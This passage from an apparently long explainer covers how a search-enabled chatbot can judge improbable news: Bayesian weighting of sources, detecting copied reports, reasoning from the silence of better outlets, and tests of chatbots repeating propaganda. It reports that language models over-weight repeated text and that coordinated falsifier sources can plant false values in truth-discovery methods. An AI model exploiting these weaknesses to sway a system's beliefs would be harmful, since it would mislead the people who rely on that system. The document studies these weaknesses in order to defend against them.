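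Further improbable claims from the same site can lower belief in the first one. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses a man named Henry who tells one unlikely story after another. Each story supports only one event, but all of them support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. In the takeover example, if the site also reports a second, unrelated takeover with a prior of 1%, the probability that the site is reliable falls to about 1%, and the credence in the first takeover falls from 9% to 2%. Reading a site's other headlines can therefore be as informative as studying the article itself. Independent sources that agree on one odd claim can have the opposite effect, as Bovens and Hartmann show in their chapter *Testimony* (2003).

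People roughly adjust their trust in a source to how expected its claims are. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short texts in which, for example, a nurse or a drug addict recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. In one experiment, 131 people rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading its claim. Expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people confirmed the increase but was inconclusive about the decrease.

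Another experiment, with 416 people, tested whether the effect carries over to other claims. Participants read a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks, and some first read an expected or unexpected claim by the same speaker. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, even though nobody had asked them to think about reliability.

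The participants also treated some sources as worse than random. When an unreliable source made a claim, their belief in the claim fell by 0.72 points in the first study and 1.73 in the repeat. Olsson's model can produce this drop because it includes sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth, but Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot, because its worst source is only uninformative.

A poor source's report of an event is rarely a reason to believe in the event less. A report should lower credence only if it is more probable when the event has not happened than when it has. Even a witness who is usually wrong can raise credence. In an example from Laplace, a witness who is right only 40% of the time reports which number was drawn from an urn that holds three. The credence that this number was drawn rises from 33% to 40%. With only two numbers in the urn, it would fall from 50% to 40%.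 A content farm that reports a takeover is much more like a witness who could have given many different false answers, so its report is no reason to think the takeover less likely than before the search.

A serious weakness of judging sources by the plausibility of their claims is that the judgement is only as good as the priors. Suppose a model gives a news site a 95% probability of being reliable, and assumes that an unreliable site would report the capture of Maduro with probability 0.05. If the model's prior for the capture is 1%, the report raises it to 79%, and the model still mostly trusts the site. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, the report raises it to only about 4%, and the probability that the site is reliable also drops to 4%. A model with too low a prior would then discount the site's later reports, including ones that could have corrected it. Collins and colleagues suggest that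 this contributes to political polarisation, because each side loses trust in the other merely for saying unexpected things.

The alternative is to compare a source's past claims with what happened. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested both methods in simulations and found conditions in which neither helps. Merdes and colleagues also conclude that neither Bovens and Hartmann's model nor Olsson's solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust when the listener has no other evidence.

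A language model can usually look up a site's older articles and check them against what it knows about events before its cutoff. The result does not depend on how plausible the takeover seems, but relying on it means assuming that the site has kept the same owner and habits. If a buyer has since filled a respectable local paper with machine-written text, the paper's older articles would make the new ones look more reliable than they are.

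## What do many pages repeating the same claim add?

Suppose the chatbot searches again and finds four more pages that report the takeover, all on sites that look like content farms. Five such pages could be close to conclusive or hardly better than one, depending on how the later four sites got the story. An **independent report** is one whose author got information about the event from somewhere other than the other reports. A journalist who phones the target company can produce one, unlike a program that rewords the first page.

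The number of pages repeating a claim is, alone, a poor guide to whether it is true, because false stories spread widely too. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

### Why followers add nothing

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether it is reasonable for a layperson to side with the larger group when experts disagree. He gives two examples that count against doing so. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. In the other, a rumour spreads among people who mostly have no access to the facts. Someone who hears the rumour from a second, third and fourth person should not find it more credible if they know that all of those people accepted it uncritically.

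Goldman supports this with the likelihood ratio. If X is the first site's report and Y the second site's, the ratio for the two together is:

P(X | event) / P(X | no event) × P(Y | X, event) / P(Y | X, no event)

The first fraction is the ratio for X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If the second site repeats everything on the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y adds nothing. If it instead republishes 40% of the first site's true stories and 40% of its false ones, the fraction is 0.4/0.4 and Y still adds nothing. Goldman calls a source like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

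A second site therefore adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the first site's claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the guru's followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, and they still add nothing to his word. Goldman describes two ways a second source can meet this condition. It may have learned the fact independently, as a second eyewitness does, or it may have looked for reasons to reject the first source's claim and found none.

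### Five reports of one takeover

The first page multiplied the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10. If the four later pages are independent reports from equally reliable sites, each of them does the same:

posterior odds = 1/99 × 10⁵ = 100,000/99

That is a credence of 100,000/100,099, or 99.9%.

Now suppose that each later site copies the first page with probability 0.9. Otherwise it decides for itself, and reports the takeover with the usual probability of 0.5 if it happened and 0.05 if it did not. Once the first page exists, the probabilities of a later report are:

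P(report | first page, event) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

P(report | first page, no event) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905

Each later page then has a ratio of only 0.95/0.905, or about 1.05. Four of them together have a ratio of about 1.21. The posterior odds are therefore 1/99 × 10 × 1.21, or about 12.1 to 99, which is a credence of 10.9%.

| Pages found | Credence if all are independent | Credence if later pages copy with probability 0.9 |
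|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 10.9% |

At this rate of copying, it would take 48 pages after the first to raise the probability of the takeover to 50%, which a single independent report would also do.

A chatbot rarely knows whether pages are copies, and even a small chance that they are makes a large difference. Suppose it is 99% sure that the four later sites decided independently, and gives the remaining 1% to all four copying at the rate above. If there was no takeover, four independent sites would all invent it with probability 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, while four copying sites would all repeat it with probability 0.905⁴, or 67%. With the two possibilities weighted by 99% and 1%, the probability that all four pages report the takeover is about 0.070 if it happened and 0.0067 if it did not. The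 combined ratio is about 10.4, so the chatbot's credence is 51% instead of 99.9%. Several poor pages can justify near certainty only if there is very good evidence that they are independent.

### When a follower does add something

Goldman reports an objection from the philosopher John Pollock, who suggested that people may treat two experts' opinions as independent until they have evidence of a connection. Each additional expert who agrees would then count as further support by default. Goldman replies that two people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. His reply is even stronger for content farms, because their articles usually derive from someone else's reporting.

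In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. His *Rumour Has It* (2006) defends rumours as an important source of justified belief. The formal argument holds whenever a follower is equally likely to repeat true and false claims, so the open question is how many real followers are like that. People who hear a rumour can drop it if it conflicts with something they know. A rumour that has passed through many such people has therefore survived some checking, whereas a program that republishes everything does none.

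In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett answers a related objection that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Lackey points out that Chad may have double-checked the answer, or made sure beforehand that Beth is good at logic. In either case, his agreement seems to count for something, even though he got the answer from her.

Barnett replies that dependence is about what an observer could have predicted. If the observer can predict Chad's answer with certainty from Beth's, Chad's answer adds nothing. If Chad finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes, the observer cannot be sure in advance that they will agree, so his agreement is evidence. Similarly, a second site's copy of the takeover story would be evidence if its editor ran every true story from the first site but stopped half of the false ones. The copy would have a likelihood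 ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and would raise the credence from 9% to 17%.

When Chad has only checked that Beth is reliable, Barnett takes the evidence to be Chad's favourable assessment of her. That assessment would be equally good evidence if Chad were ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing. Similarly, a careful newspaper's habit of relying on a small trade newsletter is a reason to trust the newsletter even on days when the newspaper doesn't repeat its stories.

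A copy can be unpredictable without being useful. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and gives the opposite of Beth's answer if it shows a six. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it adds no information to hers because the die has nothing to do with logic. Similarly, a content farm that picks stories to republish at random adds no information to the original reports.

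Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict deserves a credence of 0.9, the same as one person's verdict. Similarly, if five news sites use the same language model to write up the same ambiguous announcement, all five may publish the same misreading.

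A second source that is only partly dependent on the first can still add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, describe two experts who each base a belief on the same new book. Each applies their own expertise to it, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one. Likewise, two business reporters who separately read the same regulatory filing would provide more evidence than one.

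Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Jack Wright, in *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024), shows that statistical independence alone does not make a group's agreement more reliable. What matters is whether the connection between the members makes them agree more often on truths or on falsehoods. Take two sites that each report a takeover with probability 0.5 if it happened and 0.05 if it did not:

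- If the sites are independent, they both report a real takeover with probability 0.25 and a false one with probability 0.0025, for a ratio of 100.
- If they take real takeovers from the same official register but invent false ones separately, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0025, for a ratio of 200.
- If they find real takeovers separately but share their inventions, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.05, for a ratio of 5.

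A ratio of 5 is lower than the ratio of 10 for one page alone, so the second page would reduce the credence from 9% to 5%. This can happen where sites copy hoaxes more often than real news.

### Signs of copying

Identical wording is the easiest sign of copying to find. Plagiarism detectors break each text into short overlapping sequences and look for ones that two texts share. But a language model can reword an article so thoroughly that few sequences match, and two independent reports may share sequences because both quote the same press release.

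Links and credits can show that several pages share one source. If all five takeover pages cite the same blog post, the chatbot should read the post and treat the pages as one report until it finds that one of them added something. A missing credit is only weak evidence that a page is independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava note in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that many sites publish copied data without attribution.

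Timestamps help show which page copied which, since a page cannot copy one that did not exist yet. Four pages that appear within minutes of the first are probably copies, especially if the story would have taken hours to check. But the displayed date may be wrong, as with the 2021 stories that reappeared as "updates" in 2025, and the earliest page a search finds may be a copy of one the search missed.

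Shared errors are usually the strongest sign that pages are not independent. Two independent reporters should both give the correct name of the law firm that handled a takeover, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake, because there are many ways to get the name wrong.

For their main test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that an independent source gives a false value for 20% of items, that each item has 100 equally likely false values, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both give the same false value with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, these probabilities rise to 0.768 and about 0.16. Copying therefore makes a shared true value only 1.2 times as probable, but a shared false value about 400 times as probable. Each item on which the sources differ divides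 the odds of copying by five.

Dong and colleagues started from a 20% probability that any two sources are connected. One shared true value raises it to 23%, and one shared false value raises it to 99%. The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all false values are equally likely. If the target company moved last year, several independent reporters might give its old address, and their agreement would be weak evidence of copying. The researchers extend their method to handle such cases.

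### Estimating accuracy and copying together

Detecting copying from shared errors requires knowing which values are wrong, and this is easier to work out when it is already known which sources are copies. Dong and colleagues deal with this circularity by estimating both repeatedly, using each estimate to improve the other. Their method belongs to truth discovery, the study of how to find the true values when databases or websites conflict.

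In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all of them, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, with some changes.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
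| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong values for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy because it in effect counts source 3 three times. The algorithm first estimates how likely each pair of sources is to be connected. The true values are still unknown at this stage, so it relies mostly on how many values the sources share. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5, and 0.87 to sources 1 and 2, which share three values.

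Next it counts votes, with a discount for probable copying. The first source to give a value gets a full vote. A second source that is 99% likely to be connected to it, and that would copy 80% of its values, gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.21 of a vote. A third gets about 0.04. "Washington" therefore gets about 1.25 votes instead of three. "Google" narrowly wins with 1.30 because the connection between sources 1 and 2 is a little less certain.

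The algorithm then treats the winning values as true and estimates the connections again. Sources 1 and 2 now appear to share only true values, so the probability that they are connected falls from 0.87 to 0.18. Sources 3, 4 and 5 still share two or three false values, so the probabilities that they are connected stay close to 1. Google's lead grows to 1.85 votes against 1.25. When the results stop changing, four of the five employers are correct. Carey's is still wrong because BEA has 1.25 votes, while UC Irvine and AT&T have one each.

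A fuller version also weights each vote by the source's estimated accuracy, which it calculates from the current probabilities of the source's values. Source 1 gains weight with each round, and in the fourth round UC Irvine overtakes BEA. After 11 rounds, the algorithm estimates the accuracy of the five sources at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%. The true figures are 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

Weighting sources by accuracy can do harm if copying is ignored. In this example, sources 3 and 4 would seem the most accurate because other sources agree with them so often, and their errors would gain weight. In one set of simulations with many copiers, methods that adjusted for accuracy but not copying did worse than a simple majority vote.

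Dong and colleagues also tested the algorithm on real data from AbeBooks, a website where 877 bookshops had listed 1,263 computer science books with their authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the right authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, also accounting for the shops' accuracy raised it to 87%, and treating similar lists as partial support for each other raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time, which was worse than a vote among all the shops.

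The method needs many items on which sources overlap, and its results become worse and less stable when there are few. This is a problem for news, because a single takeover report is only one item. A chatbot would have to compare the five sites' older articles to find out whether the sites regularly share mistakes, which is possible for content farms because they publish so much.

Sources that copy only some of their content are harder to detect. Dong and colleagues simulated falsifiers trying to plant one false value among 25 ordinary sources. One falsifier acted as the original and the rest copied from it. When they copied everything, even 1,000 falsifiers failed. When they copied half of their values and filled in the rest at random, they looked like independent sources, and six were enough. Four were enough when the original falsifier was right about everything else and the others copied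 80% of its values, but it took more than 700 of these accurate falsifiers to plant five false values. A network of sites that normally republishes accurate news and occasionally adds an invention would therefore be a serious problem for this method, at least until it had added several.

The algorithm also chooses among competing values and gives each the same prior. If five pages report the takeover and no page denies it, the algorithm accepts the report, however improbable the takeover was beforehand. A chatbot can still use the estimated rate of copying, but it has to combine that rate with its own prior, as in the calculation above. Because the algorithm works from a single snapshot of the data, it also ignores timestamps.

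### What models do with repeated text

A language model that reads several retrieved pages has no such algorithm built in, and experiments suggest that it gives copies too much weight. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families to see which source a model follows when two conflict, and whether repetition changes its choice.

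The researchers invented people, organisations, buildings and other things so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each test showed a model two tables about the same invented thing that differed in one value. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers presented each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because many models favour the table in one position, either first or second.

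To measure a source's influence, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to an answer when neither table named a source, and again when both did. The model's preference for a source is the second probability minus the first, averaged over all pairs. For example, if a model gives the 1986 date 50% without any names, and 70% when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any tendency to choose 1986 for other reasons.

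All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

This order is a sensible rough default, but it is easy to exploit. The newspapers in the test were invented too, with names that followed patterns such as "The [place] Herald", so the models could judge them only by name. A content farm or propaganda site can choose such a name, as the "Flagstaff Post" did.

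The researchers then set a government agency against social media users, the kinds of source that ranked highest and lowest, and gave the users' side more support in three different ways:

- When two different users each had their own copy of the same table, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. The average preference moved by 33.9 points.
- When the names of both users stood above a single copy of the table, the models kept to the government's answer, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points.
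- When one user's table simply appeared twice under the same name, all the models switched again, and the preference moved by 30.0 points.

The last result shows **repetition bias**, a model's tendency to favour a claim because its text appears more than once, regardless of how many independent sources it has. By Goldman's argument, a second copy of the same user's table should add no evidence, while a table from a second user might add some. The models reacted strongly to the second copy and only slightly to the second user. In most cases, repeating a table with no source also made models prefer it to one with a named source.

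People have a similar weakness, called the **illusory truth effect**. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen or heard it before, whether it is true or false. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1977 to 2018 in which one repetition was enough to produce the effect, and a 1992 study in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. Psychologists usually explain the effect by familiarity, since a statement is easier to take in the second time. A person may also have forgotten where the statement first came from. The models had both copies in their input at once, each with the source's name above it, so their similar behavior may have a different cause.

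The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This warning generally weakened the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of sources. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights, was the exception.

Training worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, as a teacher. They then trained the model to match the probabilities the teacher gave without repetition, whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. The training examples involved only newspapers and named people, while the final test used government agencies and social media users.

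This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, in the contest between a government agency and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In the contest between government and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

These figures come from one small model, and a model needs to learn more than to ignore repetition. After the training, the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two names above one table. That is right if one user copied the other. If the two reports are independent, the second deserves full weight, and in the takeover example it would raise the credence from 9% to 50%. Nothing in the training examples would teach a model to tell these cases apart.

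The test is also simpler than a web search. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, had to answer without reasoning step by step, so today's leading systems may do better. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the best answer to most of these conflicts, most models still seldom chose it. Without named sources, only one of the 13 gave it more than half of the probability. Both values were always equally plausible, so the results do not show how repetition affects a model's judgment of a claim that is unlikely to begin with, such as the baldness cure. The repeated tables were also identical, so a simple program could have removed the duplicates before the model saw them. Copied news is harder to remove, because five content farms can each word the same takeover story differently.

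## What does the silence of better sources show?

After the chatbot allows for copying, the five pages raise its credence in the takeover to about 11%. Its search also found no report from a news agency, a financial newspaper or another outlet that checks its stories. If the two companies are large, that is surprising, because such outlets compete to report large deals.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

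People often take a lack of news coverage as evidence that a claim is false. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), calls beliefs that rest on this reasoning "coverage-supported". Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, gives the example of a woman in Manhattan who overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim, partly because the New York Times would have reported a war.

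Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, lists five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for such a belief to count as knowledge:

- Somebody in the person's community, such as a newspaper, tends to report on matters of this kind.
- That source reliably discovers and publishes the truth about them.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The person has come across no such report.
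- The person would have come across one if the source had published it.

All five hold for the woman in Manhattan. They usually don't all hold for a merger of two family firms, because no newspaper reliably finds out about such mergers.

A coverage-supported belief can also be reasonable without being knowledge. Suppose a fault had stopped the woman's newspapers from publishing for an hour. On Goldberg's account, she could still reasonably dismiss the rumour, as long as her general sense of how news reaches her was sound. A chatbot is in the same position if its search tool fails but returns an empty list. If the tool returns an error message instead, the chatbot hasn't learned whether better sources reported the event, and should search again.

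### Silence as a likelihood ratio

Goldberg's conditions either hold or fail, but a credence needs degrees. **Coverage** is the probability that better sources would have reported an event by now, and that the model would have found the report, had the event happened. The likelihood ratio of an unsuccessful search is:

P(no good report found | event) / P(no good report found | no event)

The top of this fraction is 1 minus the coverage. Suppose a large takeover would have a coverage of 0.8 after a week, so the chatbot would find no good report of a real one with probability 0.2. If there was no takeover, it would find none with probability 0.99, which is slightly below 1 because good outlets make mistakes too. For example, Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013, *The epistemology of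 absence-based inference*).

The five pages left the odds at about 12.1 to 99, so:

posterior odds = 12.1/99 × 0.2/0.99 ≈ 2.4/99

That is a credence of about 2.4%. If the two firms are tiny, good outlets would probably ignore the deal, and the probability that the chatbot finds no good report of a real takeover might be 0.95. The ratio is then 0.95/0.99, so the credence barely changes.

| Coverage | P(no good report found \| event) | Likelihood ratio | Credence after the search |
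|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 10.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 5.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Even at a coverage of 0.8, the takeover's probability is still above the initial 1%, because the poor pages raise it more than the silence lowers it. The silence brings it below 1% only when coverage is above about 0.92.

A popular saying holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule, this cannot be right. Before the search for good reports, the chatbot's credence was 10.9%, and there was a 9.6% chance that the search would find one. Finding one would have raised the credence to 91%, since the ratio would have been 0.8/0.01 = 80. The two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the credence before the search:

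0.096 × 91% + 0.904 × 2.4% ≈ 10.9%

So if a good report would raise the credence, its absence must lower it, though often by very little.

Wallach (2019) argues in *Inference from absence* that missing evidence matters much only where we would strongly expect to find that evidence. Fossils are so rare that the coelacanth, a fish, left no known trace for 66 million years and then turned up alive in the 20th century. Settlements leave far more behind. In the Araba valley in Israel, archaeologists found substantial quantities of camel bones only in layers from the late tenth century BC onward, and concluded that camels arrived in the region then. A single fragment from a lower layer didn't change their conclusion, because small objects can move between layers. Similarly, a few poor pages reporting a very large takeover shouldn't outweigh the silence of better sources, which we would expect to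 cover it. Their silence about the takeover of a small firm is weaker evidence, because they might not cover it even if it happened.

### When the silence and the pages are connected

Multiplying the odds by 0.2/0.99 assumes that the poor pages and the silence of better sources are independent given the truth. This means that if the takeover happened, the chatbot is equally likely to find a good report whether or not content farms reported it, and the same holds if the takeover didn't happen.

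This assumption often fails, because content farms take most of their stories from other publishers. If the takeover is real and five content farms have the story, a good outlet has probably published it too. The probability of finding no good report, given a real takeover and these five pages, might then be 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the credence in the takeover would fall to 0.6%.

The connection can also favour the claim. A newspaper may break the story but block the chatbot from its site, while content farms that copy the article allow it in. If the chatbot has a 0.6 probability of missing the original in such a case, its credence in the claim is about 7%. Credits on the copied pages can help it decide which case it faces. If a page credits the story to a newspaper that the chatbot can search freely, and the newspaper has no such story, that is strong evidence against the claim.

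Good outlets also depend on each other. Suppose ten newspapers each had a 0.2 probability of missing a large takeover. If they missed stories independently, all ten would miss about one takeover in ten million. But Pedersen and Kallestrup point out that news often passes through a chain, with national agencies relying on a global agency, which relies on its own reporters. If the global agency's reporter misses the takeover, all ten newspapers may miss it. The chatbot should therefore estimate a single probability that the whole group would miss the takeover, just as it should not count five copies of a report as five reports.

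### What sets coverage for a model

A report can fail to reach a reader at several points. For historical records, Wallach cites David Henige's list: somebody has to witness an event and record it, and the record has to survive until somebody finds and understands it. For a chatbot, a good outlet has to publish a report, the search engine has to index it, and the chatbot's query has to retrieve it in a form the chatbot can read. If we invent probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.87 for these steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, coverage is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.8.

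Newsworthiness mostly affects the first step. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, holds that coverage extends only to the broad outlines of matters of public interest. He imagines a video that gives the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4. The news would not have reported so small a revision, so a viewer can't dismiss the video just because the news didn't mention it. The same limit applies to details within a story. If good outlets report a takeover but not the price that a content farm gives, they may simply have left the price out.

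Time affects the first two steps. An hour after the companies sign, the chatbot might miss a real takeover with probability 0.9, so an unsuccessful search lowers its credence only from 10.9% to 10.0%. The chatbot should measure time from the supposed event, not from the user's question. The search index adds a delay, because a newspaper may publish a story before the search engine has visited the page. A chatbot that assumes the index is current will overestimate its coverage of breaking stories.

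A chatbot can miss even prominent news because of language or region. Suppose the companies are Finnish and the chatbot searches only in English, so the probability of retrieving a readable report falls from 0.87 to 0.3. Coverage then falls to 0.28, and the silence lowers the credence only to 8%, although every newspaper in Helsinki may have the story. A second search in Finnish could restore most of the lost coverage, and if it also found nothing, the silence would be much stronger evidence against the report.

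Paywalls and crawler bans can also hide articles from a chatbot. A paywall may leave the headline and first sentence visible, which is often enough to confirm that a takeover happened, but a crawler ban may hide the whole page. Many reputable news sites ban crawlers, so a chatbot should not assume that it can read everything a person could.

People can meet Goldberg's fifth condition without trying, because they hear big news from colleagues, radios and phones. But a language model has no coverage of events after its training cutoff until it searches or someone supplies news in its input.

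The lack of a report in the training data is therefore no evidence about later events. The training data would contain no report of the takeover if it happened after the last training text was written, and none if it did not happen. The probability of finding no report is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence does not change. The lack of news about Maduro's capture in text that ended in 2024 did not support ChatGPT's denial that it had happened.

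Training data can be evidence against a report of an event after the model's cutoff if the report also makes claims about events before it. Suppose the cutoff was last year, and a page says that a recent takeover ended a famous three-year legal battle. The battle would have started before the cutoff, so the training data should mention it. If it doesn't, that is evidence against that part of the story. The evidence is much weaker when the missing event would have happened in the last weeks before the cutoff, because the training data contains little about that period.

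### How long confirmation takes

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) measured how long it took to settle rumours on Twitter. Journalists on the team followed nine stories in 2014 and 2015, including the siege of a café in Sydney, the Germanwings plane crash and a rumour that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto. They identified rumours among widely shared posts, judged whether each rumour was true, and looked for the post that settled it.

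The researchers analysed 330 conversation threads about rumours. The rumour proved true in 159 threads, proved false in 68, and remained unverified in 103. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to confirm, while the median false one took more than 14 hours to refute. Among true rumours with a post that settled the question, the vast majority were confirmed within 5 hours.

One likely reason for the gap is that a single police statement can confirm a rumour, while refuting one may mean waiting for evidence. In March 2015, Vladimir Putin did not appear in public for ten days, and rumours spread that he was ill, dead or facing a coup. He denied the reports about his health when he spoke on the eleventh day.

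The lack of a refutation in the first few hours is therefore very weak evidence that a rumour is true. A lack of confirmation becomes informative sooner, but the study's medians make it look more informative than it is. Suppose that people confirm 90% of true rumours and refute 20% of false ones within five hours. A true rumour would then be one eighth as likely as a false one to still be open (0.1/0.8). Of the 227 threads with a known outcome, 70% were about a true rumour, so the probability that an open rumour is true would fall from 70% to 23%.

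However, the journalists found a post that settled the rumour for only 129 of those 227 threads. Some of the others may have been settled outside Twitter or after the team stopped collecting posts. If true and false rumours were equally likely to lack such a post, the probability of still being open on Twitter after five hours would be about 0.49 for a true rumour and 0.89 for a false one. The credence would then fall only to 56%. A model that based its expectations only on the settled rumours would dismiss too many true ones.

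Many threads in the study discussed the same story, so it also covers fewer separate cases than threads. Most threads came from major events that reporters were already following, so a small firm's takeover could take much longer to confirm. Zubiaga and colleagues also found that news organisations' posts, which tended to sound certain and cite evidence, often contained unverified information that led to false rumours. In the first hours of a big story, 0.99 may therefore be too high a probability that good outlets stay silent about something that did not happen.

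### Events the press neglects

The most serious objection to reasoning from silence is that the press ignores some people and places. Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. Jim overhears a colleague say that the police regularly stop Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. In the example, the colleague is right, and racial injustice is why Jim had not already heard about the stops.

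Bayruns García describes two ways this can happen. Prejudice can make news organisations less likely to uncover and report such treatment, for instance because reporters give too little credence to the people who describe it. Even when a newspaper publishes the facts, the structure of an unjust society can keep them from reaching people who don't already know them.

Goldberg's 2022 newspaper column, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, gives further examples, including conditions in local prisons and sexual harassment at British universities. He also notes that many people still expect the local news coverage they had before so many outlets closed. Good news can go unreported too. When Goldberg told a well-informed friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it.

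Jim overestimated how likely the newspaper was to report such stops. Suppose his colleague's account had raised his credence to 50%. If he thought the newspaper would report such a stop with probability 0.9, its silence would lower his credence to 9%. If the true probability was 0.1, his credence should have fallen only to 47%. Bayes' rule therefore does not require anyone who estimates coverage correctly to disbelieve the colleague.

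That estimate is hard to get right because stories that newspapers never published are not in their archives. A model that has learned from those archives what the press reports may not account for the missing stories. Levy acknowledges a version of this problem. Someone who wrongly relies on coverage may have the same reasons, from their own point of view, as someone who rightly relies on it. The objection therefore does not invalidate the inference, but it is a strong reason not to assume high coverage by default.

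A better estimate starts from a list of events compiled without using the news. A researcher could sample takeovers from an official company register and count how many a chatbot can find in good outlets, separately by firm size and country. This is much harder for police stops, because the police may be the only ones who keep records. Complaints, court cases and surveys of residents could supply some of the missing information, though each also misses some people.

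Even a correct estimate leaves places with little news coverage at a disadvantage. For a large takeover in New York, a search will usually push the model's credence close to 0% or well above 50%. For a takeover of a tiny firm in a town without a newspaper, silence from better sources leaves it at 10.5%, whether or not the deal is real. The model then needs another kind of evidence to settle the question, such as an entry in the company register or a notice from the firm's new owner.

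## How often do chatbots with web search repeat false reports?

In tests from 2026, popular chatbots corrected most of the false news stories researchers asked them about, but repeated a sizeable minority. The rate depends heavily on which stories the researchers choose, how they phrase the questions and what they count as a failure.

### False stories about current events

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied fact checks of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading question (why did this happen?) about each narrative. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access, all 30 questions.

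On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the beginning, accurately analysed the claim or its sources, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure.

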